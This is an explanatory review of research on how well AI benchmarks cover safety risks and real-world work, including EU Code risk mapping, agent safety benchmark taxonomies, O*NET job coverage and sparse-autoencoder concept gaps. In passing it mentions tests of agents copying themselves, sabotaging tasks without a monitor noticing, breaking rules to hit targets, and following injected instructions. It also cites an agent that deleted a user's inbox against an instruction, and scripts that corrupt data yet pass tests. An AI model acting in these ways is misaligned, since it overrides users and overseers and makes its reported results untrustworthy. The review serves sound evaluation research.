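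Finally, Prandi and colleagues combined the entries into four systemic risks. The Code does not say which entries belong to which risk, so the team's experts decided. They report coverage of 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control. They calculated each figure by dividing the number of labels by the number of questions, so a question with two relevant labels counts twice. Nearly all of the 88.2% comes from hallucination and bias, and manipulation itself accounts for only 0.3%. Of the 844 labels under loss of control, 813 are for misalignment and 31 are for the other entries. Most of the misalignment questions test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

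### What "zero" refers to

*Bench-2-CoP* states in its abstract that three capabilities central to loss of control receive no coverage "in the entire benchmark corpus". This is true of the six benchmarks, but they mostly test general knowledge and reasoning, and nobody designed them to measure dangerous capabilities. RepliBench, also from 2025, has 86 tasks that test whether a model can copy itself to other computers. SHADE-Arena, from the same year, tests whether agents can sabotage a task without a monitor noticing.

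Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that other safety tests exist, but say they wanted to examine what the big developers publicly offer as evidence. That aim is reasonable, but the corpus doesn't quite fit it. Their table of benchmarks in use shows that both OpenAI and Anthropic report biosecurity tests from the organisation SecureBio. The team left these tests out, although they are the only item in the table aimed squarely at biological threats. It included BBQ and TruthfulQA, which also have two users each among the five companies, and added Humanity's Last Exam, which none of the documents mentioned. So the finding of 17 questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats partly reflects the team's choice of benchmarks.

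### Agent safety benchmarks

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, started instead with benchmarks designed to test safety. They searched up to March 2026 and found 40 that test how agents behave, as well as five related datasets and defence tools that they excluded from the main counts. They compared the 40 with ten risks from the research literature.

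Li and colleagues' coverage matrix has a row for each benchmark and a column for each risk. Coverage is primary if testing the risk is one of the benchmark's explicit aims, and secondary if some test cases touch on the risk but testing it is not a stated aim. The first author read every paper and filled in the matrix. Three language models then checked it for mistakes and suggested no change to 99.1% of the cells. Li and colleagues warn that this was not an independent check, because the models could see the existing entries and may have deferred to them.

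| Risk | Benchmarks with primary coverage | Gaps that Li and colleagues name |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | 9 | errors that spread from agent to agent |
| Memory and stored state | 7 | safety instructions lost when an agent summarises its history |
| Autonomy and loss of control | 6 | deception in realistic deployments |
| Privacy | 6 | privacy apart from other risks |
| Prompt injection | 5 | |
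| Misuse of tools by mistake | 5 | |
| Harmful requests from users | 4 | |
| Misaligned goals | 4 | |
| Effects on the environment | 3 | almost everything except household robots |
| Robustness | 0 | consistency when the wording changes, errors that build up over many steps |

A single entry can hide a gap in testing, even for the best-covered risk. Several of the nine multi-agent benchmarks put a bad agent in a group. PsySafe, for instance, gives some agents "dark" personality traits and measures whether dangerous behaviour spreads. None of the nine tests what happens when one agent makes an honest mistake and the others build on it. All nine also confine the agents to a sandbox with a fixed set of tools.

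The six benchmarks devoted to memory all involve an attacker who plants something harmful, so they miss a risk that arises in ordinary use. When an agent's working memory fills up, the software summarises what has happened so far, and the summary may omit an instruction such as "confirm before acting". Li and colleagues cite an incident from February 2026 in which an agent started deleting a user's inbox despite that instruction.

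The matrix counts stated aims, so a benchmark that tests a risk in name only still gets primary coverage. It also counts each benchmark once, whether it has 40 scenarios or 2,000 test cases. The team also coded the benchmarks' methods, which helps show what the matrix misses. For example, 24 of the 40 benchmarks measure only safety and not whether the agent does anything useful, so a model that refuses every request could get a perfect score on many of them.

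### Whether the benchmarks agree

Coverage would be more reassuring if different benchmarks for the same risk gave similar results. Li and colleagues collected results for 12 models on four benchmarks. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful requests. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether agents break rules to meet a target. The table gives the percentage of unsafe results for five of the models.

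| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 100 | 0 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 100 | 0 | 45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 74 | 40 | 2 | 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | not completed | 92 | 42 | 16 |

To compare the rankings, the team used Kendall's coefficient of concordance. Without ties, it is

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

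where $m$ is the number of benchmarks and $n$ the number of models. To get $S$, one adds up each model's ranks, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares of these differences. Identical rankings give 1. The result was 0.10, with a p-value of 0.94, which Li and colleagues describe as no better than random. It is actually a little worse, since four random rankings give 0.25 on average.

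The four benchmarks cover three different risks, so these results don't show that benchmarks for the same risk disagree. A model that refuses harmful requests may still follow hidden instructions. Only AgentDojo and InjecAgent test the same risk, and their rankings are hard to compare because ten of the 12 models tie at zero on InjecAgent. Their absolute results differ, however. Attacks on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always succeeded on one of the two benchmarks and never on the other.

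That result is strange enough to suggest a mistake. Li and colleagues calculated the AgentDojo figure by subtracting a "security" score from 1. If that score already counted successful attacks, the subtraction reversed the ranking. The three leading models would then have resisted every attack, as they did on InjecAgent, and Grok 4.20 would be the least safe model on three benchmarks and the second least safe on the fourth. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo results are genuine because the ranking is similar across most of the benchmark's simulated workplaces, but a reversed ranking would be just as consistent. Until somebody checks the calculation, the figure of 0.10 is weak evidence that safety benchmarks give contradictory results.

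### Risks that no one has listed

A reference list can reveal missing tests only for risks that are on it. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and uses a matrix to classify the risks they test by whether people are aware of them and whether people understand them.

- **Known knowns** (170 benchmarks): documented problems with predefined tests, such as a fixed set of prompts for toxic language.
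- **Known unknowns** (33): expected problems whose exact form is unclear. GPTFuzz, for example, automatically generates new prompts to get around a model's safeguards.
- **Unknown knowns** (5): problems that researchers in other fields understand but safety testers overlook, such as a self-driving system meeting road conditions unlike those in its training data.
- **Unknown unknowns** (2): behaviour that nobody had predicted. In one of the two, researchers had a language model write large numbers of tests and discovered unexpected tendencies.

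The first group makes up 81% of the total, which Yu and colleagues regard as a serious imbalance. This is partly because a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule nearly always tests something its designers had in mind. The team also searched only for papers that use the word "benchmark", and researchers who use open-ended methods to find unlisted risks may well not call the result a benchmark.

The boundaries between the groups are also uncertain. The team put AgentDojo among the known unknowns but InjecAgent among the known knowns, although both test prompt injection. One of the five unknown knowns is a paper on children's rights and data, and the reviewers marked "not applicable" for whether it uses a fixed dataset. One author coded each benchmark and another checked the result, and the team describes the exact counts as indicative. Many such errors would not change the broad finding that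 most benchmarks test predefined risks, but they might change the counts of five and two.

Yu and colleagues also found that only 72 of the 210 papers (34%) clearly state which risks they leave out, though many of the others do so in part. The review uses the word "uncover" for these risks, which is easy to misread as "find". But the coding instructions refer to risks that a benchmark does *not* cover, and the recommendation based on this figure is about documenting blind spots.

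### Comparing the three studies

The three studies count different things, so their results can look contradictory when they aren't.

| | Prandi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they examined | 6 well-known benchmarks | 40 agent safety benchmarks | 210 safety benchmarks |
| What they counted | questions | benchmarks | benchmarks |
| Reference list | 22 entries from the EU Code | 10 risks from the literature | none, only four states of knowledge |
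| Who assigned the labels | an LLM judge | one researcher | one author, checked by another |
| Best use | finding risks that popular tests ignore | finding risks with no dedicated test | finding common weaknesses in method |

A regulator might want to know whether anyone tests for loss of control. According to Prandi and colleagues, the tests that developers most often report contain almost nothing on it. Li and colleagues list six benchmarks for it, all sandboxed and dating from 2025 or 2026, of which only one had passed peer review by early 2026. Yu and colleagues, who did not count benchmarks by subject, found that 68% of safety benchmarks rely on single questions and answers, which would be a poor way to test for a risk that unfolds over many steps. The regulator could reasonably conclude that developers should report results from the newer tests, and that those tests need more checking.

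None of the three studies can show how many *sound* items exist for a given risk across the whole field. Labelling the individual tasks in Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks would be a useful step towards counting them, provided that people checked enough examples of the rare entries.

### Ten recommendations for safety benchmarks

Yu and colleagues base their advice on safety engineering. Three of their ten recommendations concern coverage. They advise designers to state which risks they leave out, look for new risks through automated attacks or public submissions, and treat familiar machine-learning problems such as contamination and biased labelling as safety issues.

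Three more recommendations concern the size of a risk. Designers should describe results as observed frequencies unless they have related those results to how often people make such requests. They should also justify their severity scales and report uncertainty. Of the 210 benchmarks, 79% mainly report pass and failure rates, and only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harm. Only 14 of those 36 give a principled reason for their scale.

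The remaining four concern whether scores reflect real harm. Designers who follow them define each harm and say whose values the definition reflects, record the exact versions of models and prompts, base test cases on real use, and keep revising the benchmark with help from the people affected.

The idea behind the second group is that risk is severity times likelihood. Yu and colleagues write this as

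$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}] = B \times C \times S$$

where $B$ is the failure rate on the benchmark, $C$ is how often the relevant situation arises in real use and $S$ is the severity of each harm. Most benchmarks report only $B$.

Even a rough value for $C$ can change how two risks compare. On the safety benchmark AIR 2024, GPT-4 Turbo failed to refuse 34.7% of prompts for sexual content and 31.8% of those on violence and extremism. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, sexual content was about 7.5 times as common as violence and extremism. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its frequency gives expected rates of 2.1% and 0.25%, an eightfold difference in exposure despite similar benchmark scores. The calculation assumes that the model fails as often in real conversations as on prompts designed to make it fail, which is doubtful.

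Severity is harder to estimate. In a worked example on copyright, Yu and colleagues multiply a 0.6% failure rate by the share of conversations that use known tricks for evading safeguards (1%), the share of complaints that lead to a lawsuit (0.2%), 3.65 million queries a year and damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. But $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to the largest awards. Expected harm should be calculated with the ordinary average. If the awards follow a log-normal distribution with the spread that the team reports, the ordinary average is about 13 times higher and the annual figure is closer to $180,000. This difference is more than tenfold, so it matters even though the team presents the example only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

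They also built a small benchmark on how chatbots respond to American teenagers with mental-health problems. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave responses below the standard in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because of the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of teenagers and Claude 3%. This estimate is useful for deciding where a fix would help the most people, but it doesn't show which model is safer.

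To make the recommendations easier to apply, Yu and colleagues turned them into a checklist of 37 items, each marked as low, medium or high effort. For example, stating which risks a benchmark excludes takes little effort, while involving affected communities takes a lot. They tried the checklist on AIR 2024, whose designers drew their list of risks from eight government regulations and 16 company policies. AIR 2024 fully met seven items, partly met 15 and failed 15. It did well on documenting coverage because its designers had compared three earlier safety benchmarks with their list and found that the best covered 71% of the detailed risk categories. It did badly on finding new risks and reporting uncertainty. Yu and colleagues tested the checklist on only this benchmark, so it is unclear whether two readers would agree on what counts as partly meeting an item.

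## Comparing benchmarks with the work people do

Lists of risks leave out most of the useful things that people want AI to do. To find useful abilities that benchmarks don't test, researchers compare benchmarks with descriptions of human jobs. They usually use O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The department maintains it for career advice, workforce planning and research, so it wasn't designed to fit existing benchmarks.

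### How O\*NET divides up work

O\*NET groups jobs into families, such as legal work, then divides families into occupations, such as lawyers, and occupations into tasks. The full classification has 23 families and 1,016 occupations. O\*NET has task lists for 923 of the occupations, in 22 families, because it collects no task data on military jobs.

O\*NET's *Task Statements* file contains 18,797 tasks, or about 20 per occupation. Each entry records whether the task is a core part of the occupation, how many people responded to the survey about it, and when. For example, conducting surveys and collecting data is a core task for one group of researchers, in an entry with 26 respondents dated August 2025.

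The tasks vary greatly in scope. One of the 22 tasks for lawyers is to prepare, draft and review legal documents, including wills, patent applications, mortgages and leases. Another is to supervise legal assistants. Each counts as one entry in a coverage calculation, so a few benchmark items about leases could be enough to mark the whole document task as tested, including wills and patent applications.

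O\*NET also describes work in terms that apply to many jobs. It has 41 general work activities, such as "getting information" and "resolving conflicts and negotiating", and a longer list of detailed ones, such as studying a script to work out what a project requires. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) explains that a task belongs to a single occupation and may involve several detailed activities or none.

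### Matching 43 benchmarks with jobs

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares O\*NET with 43 agentic benchmarks that have 72,342 items in total. It includes a benchmark if the model acts in an interactive environment and at least some items resemble real work. Most of the benchmarks concern software, science, office work or websites, but two concern social interaction and two concern physical work.

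GPT-5 did the matching. For each item, it received the instructions and two lists. The first contained O\*NET's families, occupations and tasks, and the second contained O\*NET's work activities, which the paper calls skills. GPT-5 named every entry that the item involves. It gave a valid answer for 91.2% of items when using the first list and 95.5% when using the second.

To save money, the team had GPT-5 label only 10,288 of the items. They sampled each large benchmark in batches of five until further batches added little coverage. The three largest benchmarks make up 68% of all the items but only 14% of the sample. Sampling this way stops a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results, as MMLU did in *Bench-2-CoP*, but the percentages describe the sample and not the whole collection. The team tested the stopping rule by reshuffling only the sampled items 500 times, so the test can't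 show whether the other 62,054 would have added anything.

The paper gives two different accounts of how people checked GPT-5's labels. In the main text, two people examined 90 items, and agreement with the model was 90.9% for job families and 89.3% for activities. In the appendix, three graduate students examined 20 items from each benchmark and agreed with the model 92% and 93% of the time. The checkers graded the model's answers instead of labelling the items themselves, so they may have accepted plausible labels they would not have chosen.

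### Where the items are concentrated

Computing and mathematical jobs make up 7.6% of US employment but account for by far the most benchmark items. Wang and colleagues contrast these jobs with three other job families where agents could help soon because most of the work is digital.

| Job family | Share of work that is digital | Share of benchmark items |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
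| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

The item percentages are shares of 19,179. This total is larger than the number of items sampled, probably because it counts an item once for each family it matches. If so, the whole legal family has fewer than 60 items.

The middle column is less certain. A language model classified each O\*NET task as either digital or physical, with no third option. Much of a manager's work is talking to people, and it's unclear how a task such as supervising legal assistants should be classified. The 88% figure might therefore include a lot of work that an agent at a computer could not do alone.

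For work activities, the team estimated "effective employment" by weighting the number of workers in each occupation $o$ by how important O\*NET says activity $s$ is in that occupation:

$$E_s = \sum_o \text{employment}_o \times \text{importance}_{o,s}$$

Benchmark items cluster heavily on "getting information" and "working with computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of effective employment. The average share across the 41 activities is 2.4%, so these two are about as important as the average activity but have far more items. Very few items involve interacting with other people, which is one of O\*NET's four broad categories of activity and part of almost every job.

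Wang and colleagues attribute the pattern mostly to convenience. They say designers favour work that is easy to write instructions for and easy to check with a program. They don't test this explanation directly, but it fits Bean and colleagues' finding that many benchmark authors choose items partly for convenience.

### Mercor's map of the US economy

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published online by October 2026, uses a similar method with different rules. Mercor chose 29 agentic benchmarks that frontier models had not saturated. It favoured economically valuable work and limited the number of benchmarks per job family, because software engineering and research would otherwise have taken up most of the list. Each benchmark needed at least 25 public items, except Mercor's own APEX benchmarks, whose hidden items it could read.

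An LLM judge tagged each benchmark item with all the O\*NET tasks it seemed to match. A task counts as covered if it has at least five items, and an occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is covered. By these rules, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%) and 208 of 923 occupations (22.5%). They cover 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education. Six occupational families have no covered occupations.

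Mercor also estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. If the other 10% goes to covered tasks, those tasks' share of working time is about twice their share of all tasks. The estimate depends on how workers divide their time among tasks, and Mercor took these shares from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who derived them with a language model. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, derive shares from O\*NET's survey answers about how often people do each task. Their shares represent time only if all the tasks in an occupation take equally long, but a day in court takes longer than a chat with an assistant. Neither method is based on observing people at work, so the 90% figure is rough.

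Mercor lists several limits of its analysis. The 29 benchmarks are an incomplete list, so the coverage figures must be too low, by an unknown amount. The cap on benchmarks per family lowers the figures for heavily tested work such as software engineering. Leaving out saturated benchmarks excludes tests of the tasks that are easiest for models. Mercor calls the results provisional and plans to add more benchmarks. To check the judge, experts tagged items only from the APEX benchmarks, so its accuracy on the others is unknown.

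Mercor stands to gain from this result. It makes its money by connecting experts in hundreds of fields with AI labs, and it uses APEX to measure what models can do. A map showing that most of the economy lacks tests is good advertising for both the expert business and APEX. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but other researchers should repeat the count with benchmarks that Mercor did not choose.

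### How "coverage" can be 85% or 5%

Wang and colleagues report that their benchmarks cover 56.5% of the list of jobs and 85.4% of the list of activities. Mercor's figures are much lower, at 22.5% and 4.9%, mostly because the definitions differ.

| Coverage | Entries on the list | When an entry counts as covered | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85.4% | 41 work activities | one item | 43 |
| 56.5% | 23 job families | one item | 43 |
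| 22.5% | 923 occupations | five items on at least one task | 29 |
| 4.9% | 18,797 tasks | five items | 29 |

The entries in the top two rows are inferred from the paper's percentages. The paper defines coverage as the share of all paths through the list, from the broadest category down to the most specific, which could mean thousands of paths. But the reported figures fit much shorter lists. Every job-related percentage, for all 43 benchmarks and for the total, is a multiple of 1/23 (8.7% is 2/23, 30.4% is 7/23 and 56.5% is 13/23). The activity percentages are multiples of 1/41 (85.4% is 35/41), except for three benchmarks whose figures are multiples of 1/9, which matches a coarser level of the list with nine groups of activities. So 56.5% very likely means that 13 of the 23 job families have at least one item.

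Most of the gap comes from whether coverage is counted by occupation family, occupation or task. In Mercor's own data, 16 of the 22 families (73%) have at least one covered occupation, but with the same benchmarks and the same judge, only 22.5% of occupations and 4.9% of tasks are covered. A covered occupation has on average only about four covered tasks out of roughly 20.

Coverage also depends on how many items a task needs to count as covered. Mercor's website lets readers lower this threshold from five items to one, which can only raise coverage. Even a task with five items is thinly tested, but the map shows it as covered.

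Mercor's figure for families is higher than Wang and colleagues' (73% against 56.5%), even though Mercor used fewer benchmarks and a stricter threshold. The choice of benchmarks probably explains this. Mercor picked its benchmarks partly for variety, while Wang and colleagues collected what existed, including many tests of coding and web browsing. The two judges may also have differed in how freely they assigned labels.

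Legal work receives 0.3% of the items in one study, yet 5 of its 7 occupations are covered in the other. These figures can give opposite impressions, but both are correct, because a family with seven occupations needs very few items to reach Mercor's threshold. The map shows more detail than either figure. Benchmarks test many of the tasks of lawyers but hardly any of those of legal secretaries or court clerks, whose work is just as exposed to AI. O\*NET classifies both of these occupations as office work, so their low coverage does not reduce the legal family's score.

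The studies disagree about what drives the pattern. Mercor used a regression to predict whether benchmarks cover a task, based on the occupation's wage bill (the number of workers multiplied by their average pay) and Eloundou and colleagues' labels for exposure to AI. Coverage was more likely where the wage bill was larger, and Mercor suggests that the AI community is working on the largest labour markets first. Wang and colleagues concluded that economic value matters less than convenience. Mercor's evidence is weaker on this point because it prioritised economically valuable work when choosing benchmarks, which alone could produce some of the link between wage bill and coverage. Both patterns might also be real, since benchmark designers could neglect management as a whole and still prefer the biggest occupations within each occupational family.

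### A bank's use of the 41 activities

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, mapped 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities. Hudson works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia and wanted a way to shortlist models for particular areas of banking. The benchmarks test only 24 of the activities. The other 17 are physical or managerial, such as operating vehicles, coaching people, negotiating and staffing.

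Hudson found that 452 benchmarks cover 24 of the 41 activities, while Wang and colleagues found that 43 benchmarks cover 35. By Wang and colleagues' count, OpenAI's GDPval alone covers 24 (58.5%). The most likely reason for the difference is the labelling method. Hudson assigned each benchmark as a whole to the activities it mainly exercises, while Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 to read individual items and name every activity each one involved. Wang and colleagues also included benchmarks for social and physical work.

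GPT-5 may have been too generous in matching benchmark instructions to work activities. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared a national survey of workers with measures based on logs of AI chats, and found that the log-based measures tend to put too many chats into generic activities that span many occupations. Although benchmark instructions are not chats, a judge could easily make the same mistake with "getting information", because it fits almost anything.

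Hudson's mapping also applies some labels generously. It files tests of factual recall under "evaluating information to determine compliance with standards", among other activities. Hudson warns that public benchmarks barely test compliance work, since few widely used ones deal with compliance reasoning, financial crime or Australian regulation. A bank that looked only at the list of 24 might conclude that they do test it.

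Hudson's scoring gives new specialist tests little weight at first. It weights each benchmark by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1: how well it separates the top models, what share of recent models have a score on it, and how recent those models are. A benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, so it has almost no influence even though it separates the best models very well. A good new compliance test would also have a low weight until many developers reported results, a limitation Hudson acknowledges.

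### When a benchmark tests only part of the job

A benchmark item can be classed under an occupation without resembling the work people do in it. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of items involve only one work activity and that 8.5% span more than three job families. They also split recordings of agents at work into steps and counted the steps. Outside computing, business and office work, most job families have few or no tasks with more than six steps. For comparison, filling in a tax form, calculating the credits and checking the result takes about 12 steps.

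Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, look at a different problem, which is whether the score reflects the work that an item asks for. They propose that designers record four things:

- **Represented activity:** the kind of work, chosen from 18 activities that the team derived from O\*NET, such as analysis or record-keeping.
- **Tested setting:** the materials, tools and role that the agent receives, and the point in the workflow at which it starts.
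- **Required work product:** what the agent must leave behind for the next person or system.
- **Evaluated result:** the part of that product that the score actually checks.

Hua and colleagues take one example from APEX-SWE, Mercor's benchmark for software engineering. The agent gets a file of user records and has to write a script that uploads them to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and that a non-empty file arrives in the right place, but none compares the uploaded records with the originals. Hua and colleagues describe three scripts that alter the data and still pass all six tests, though one additional check catches all three.

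Two members of the team independently examined the tests for all 25 public items of this type. In 13 of them, an agent could change established data, or make it up, and still pass. The audit relied on reading the test code, so it shows which faults the tests could miss, but not how often agents have submitted faulty solutions. The effect on published scores is unknown.

When the score leaves part of the work product unchecked, Hua and colleagues ask whether the item's materials or the benchmark's stated claim require that part. If so, they call the omission an *evaluation gap*, and the designers should either add a check or narrow the claim. (The *International AI Safety Report* uses the same phrase for the difference between tests and real use.) The upload task has an evaluation gap because its instructions require the user records. If nothing in the benchmark requires the missing part,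 the omission is a *scope boundary*. For instance, one GDPval item is about managing federal grants, and the full process also involves signing off and archiving documents. These steps are outside the benchmark's stated claim, so the score is valid for that claim, but nobody should use it as evidence about the whole process.

Whether the missing steps count as an evaluation gap depends as much on what is claimed about the model as on the test. If a company cited the same GDPval item to show that its model can do a grant manager's job, the missing steps would become an evaluation gap. Hua and colleagues also examined OfficeQA Pro, another benchmark of knowledge work, and found that in all three benchmarks the score covers only part of the work product.

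This is a serious problem for maps of coverage, because the judges used by Mercor and by Wang and colleagues read an item's instructions but not its tests. They would count the upload task as coverage of moving data between systems, even though an agent can pass after corrupting the data. Correcting this would require reading every item's verifier, and the audit of 25 suggests the correction could be large.

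### Tasks missing from O\*NET

A gap analysis based on O\*NET also depends on how well O\*NET describes jobs. The database covers only paid work in the United States, and jobs can change before anyone updates their entries. Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) tested O\*NET's task lists by asking workers what they do (*TaskNet*, National Bureau of Economic Research working paper).

*Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study in which a team interviewed 132 people in six occupations and collected 2,726 reports of tasks. Software standardised the reports and combined them into 202 statements, and 318 other workers rated how relevant and important these were. Of the 202 statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing entry. Analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted all 202, but Nordqvist cautions that this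 doesn't mean they are now in the public database.

O\*NET has only 118 tasks for these six occupations, so 79 additions would make the list two-thirds longer. Suppose benchmarks covered 12 of the original tasks, or about 10%. Coverage would fall to 6% if they covered none of the new tasks, and stay at 10% if they covered the new tasks at the same rate as the old ones. Nobody has yet matched benchmark items with the new tasks, so the true effect is unknown.

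The count of 79 tasks probably overstates how much work O\*NET misses. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports two comparisons between O\*NET and TaskNet, the new list built from interviews. TaskNet covered 89% of the tasks mentioned by workers whose interviews were not used to build it, and O\*NET covered 79%. The gap was much smaller for activities in job advertisements, where TaskNet covered 72.5% and O\*NET 70.2%. Many of the new tasks may therefore be uncommon, or may divide familiar work more finely. The first comparison could also favour TaskNet if the workers' reports came from the same kind of interview used to build it.

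TaskNet has gaps too. It matched only 75% of O\*NET's 118 tasks, so about 30 did not come up in the interviews. Some of these may be out of date, but others may not have been mentioned because an average of only 22 people were interviewed per occupation. For these six jobs, combining the two lists would give a better reference than replacing O\*NET with TaskNet.

Some of the differences come from AI itself. EconoTimes reports that Mercor, in a post about the research, attributes five new or altered tasks to the adoption of AI. They include designing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-written legal material. An old task list is especially likely to miss such tasks, and a benchmark designer who relied on one would have no reason to test whether a model can catch mistakes in a contract written by another model.

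## Finding missing concepts in a model's internal representations

People compile the lists of risks and work tasks and can leave things out. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model's internal concepts as the reference list. Its method, Competency Gaps, identifies which of these concepts become active when the model reads a benchmark. The first version, published in December 2025, covered two models, and a June 2026 revision covers five.

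### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). People can't easily read these lists. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites each list as a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, studied one that turns 3,584 activations into 16,384 entries. It has two steps:

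$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activations $x$ into the longer list $f$, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. The second step approximately reconstructs $x$ from $f$. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises non-zero entries, so usually fewer than 1% are non-zero at once. This makes each entry more likely to represent one recognisable thing, such as mathematics or misspelt words. Bohacek and colleagues call the entries concepts.

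The autoencoder learns concepts without labels, so researchers must work out afterwards what each one means. Because there are too many to label by hand, they give a language model passages that activate a concept and prompt it to describe what the passages have in common. For example, if the passages contain "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", a sensible label is "mathematics". Another model may then test the label by using it to predict which other passages activate the concept. Language models therefore both generate and evaluate the labels, and there are no reference labels to check them against.

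### The Competency Gaps method

The team runs every benchmark item through the model and its autoencoder. For concept $c$ and item $i$, they add up the concept's activation over all the tokens and divide by the number of tokens, so that long items don't count for more:

$$\tilde{s}_{c,i} = \frac{1}{|x_i|}\sum_j \text{SAE}(x_{i,j}, c)$$

Adding up these values over all the items in benchmark $b$ gives the concept's total, $T_{b,c}$. Coverage of the concept in the benchmark is this total divided by the average total for all $K$ concepts in the autoencoder:

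$$\text{coverage}_{b,c} = \frac{T_{b,c}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} T_{b,k}}$$

A value of 2 means the concept is twice as active as the average concept. A concept's coverage in a suite of benchmarks is the mean of its values across those benchmarks, with a zero for any benchmark where the concept is never active.

A concept is *missing* if its coverage in the suite is below a cut-off that the paper gives as $e^{-5}$. This is about 0.007, but the team may have meant $10^{-5}$, which programmers write as 1e-5. The number of missing concepts could depend on which they used. The tenth of the remaining concepts with the lowest coverage are *underrepresented*, so every suite has some, however thorough it is.

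To find model gaps, the team uses a separate score:

$$\text{model score}_{b,c} = \frac{1}{T_{b,c}}\sum_{i \text{ in } b} m_i\,\tilde{s}_{c,i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's result on item $i$, from 0 to 1. The score is the model's average result, with more weight on items that activate the concept more strongly. The team averages this score over the benchmarks where the concept is active, and calls the concept a model gap if that average is below the same cut-off.

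Suppose an autoencoder has only three concepts and the suite has two benchmarks, A and B.

| Concept | Total in A | Coverage in A | Total in B | Coverage in B | Coverage in suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 9 | 2.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.375 |
| Law | 3 | 0.75 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.625 |
| Refusing a request | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average total is 4 in A and 2 in B. The concept "refusing a request" is missing, so it has no model score. Suppose the total of 5 for law in B comes from two items. The model gets the item with an activation of 4 wrong and the item with an activation of 1 right. Its score for law in B is then 1/5, or 0.2, although it answered half of the items correctly.

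A concept's coverage is relative to the other concepts in the benchmark. If the designers of B add enough arithmetic items to raise the arithmetic total from 1 to 11, coverage of law in B falls from 2.5 to 0.94, even though every law item is still there. The measure also doesn't count items, so a concept that is very active in one item can get the same coverage as a concept that is slightly active in many. This makes the measure a poor way to find constructs that few items test.

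### What the method found

The main analysis used Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and an autoencoder with about 65,000 concepts. The ten benchmarks test factual accuracy, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Bohacek and colleagues found 314 concepts missing from all ten. They report this as 1%, though it is about 0.7% of the 45,199 labeled concepts. The missing concepts are mostly about the assistant itself, such as its need to explain what it can and can't do, or about law, such as "Regulatory classification and compliance requirements". The most heavily covered concepts include English football and a marker for the start of a new conversation.

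Some of the concepts about the assistant may be missing because the formula uses only the input. An assistant's explanation of its limits, for example, would normally appear in its reply to a maths question rather than in the question. The team did include replies when it analysed Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but rejecting inappropriate requests was still among the least covered concepts. Leaving out replies may therefore not explain every missing concept.

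Nine of the ten benchmarks each miss at least 30% of all concepts. The exception is Vectara, which tests whether summaries stick to their source. A benchmark could miss 65% of the concepts and still include every relevant one, because most concepts have nothing to do with any given benchmark. An LLM judge rated only 4.9% of the labelled concepts as relevant to WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a word refers to, and 34.5% as relevant to Vectara, the highest share.

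To find gaps that matter, the team used a language model to identify which missing concepts fall within each benchmark's scope. For LogicBench, its selections included "Mathematical and logical concepts across multiple languages". It is debatable whether an English logic test should cover that.

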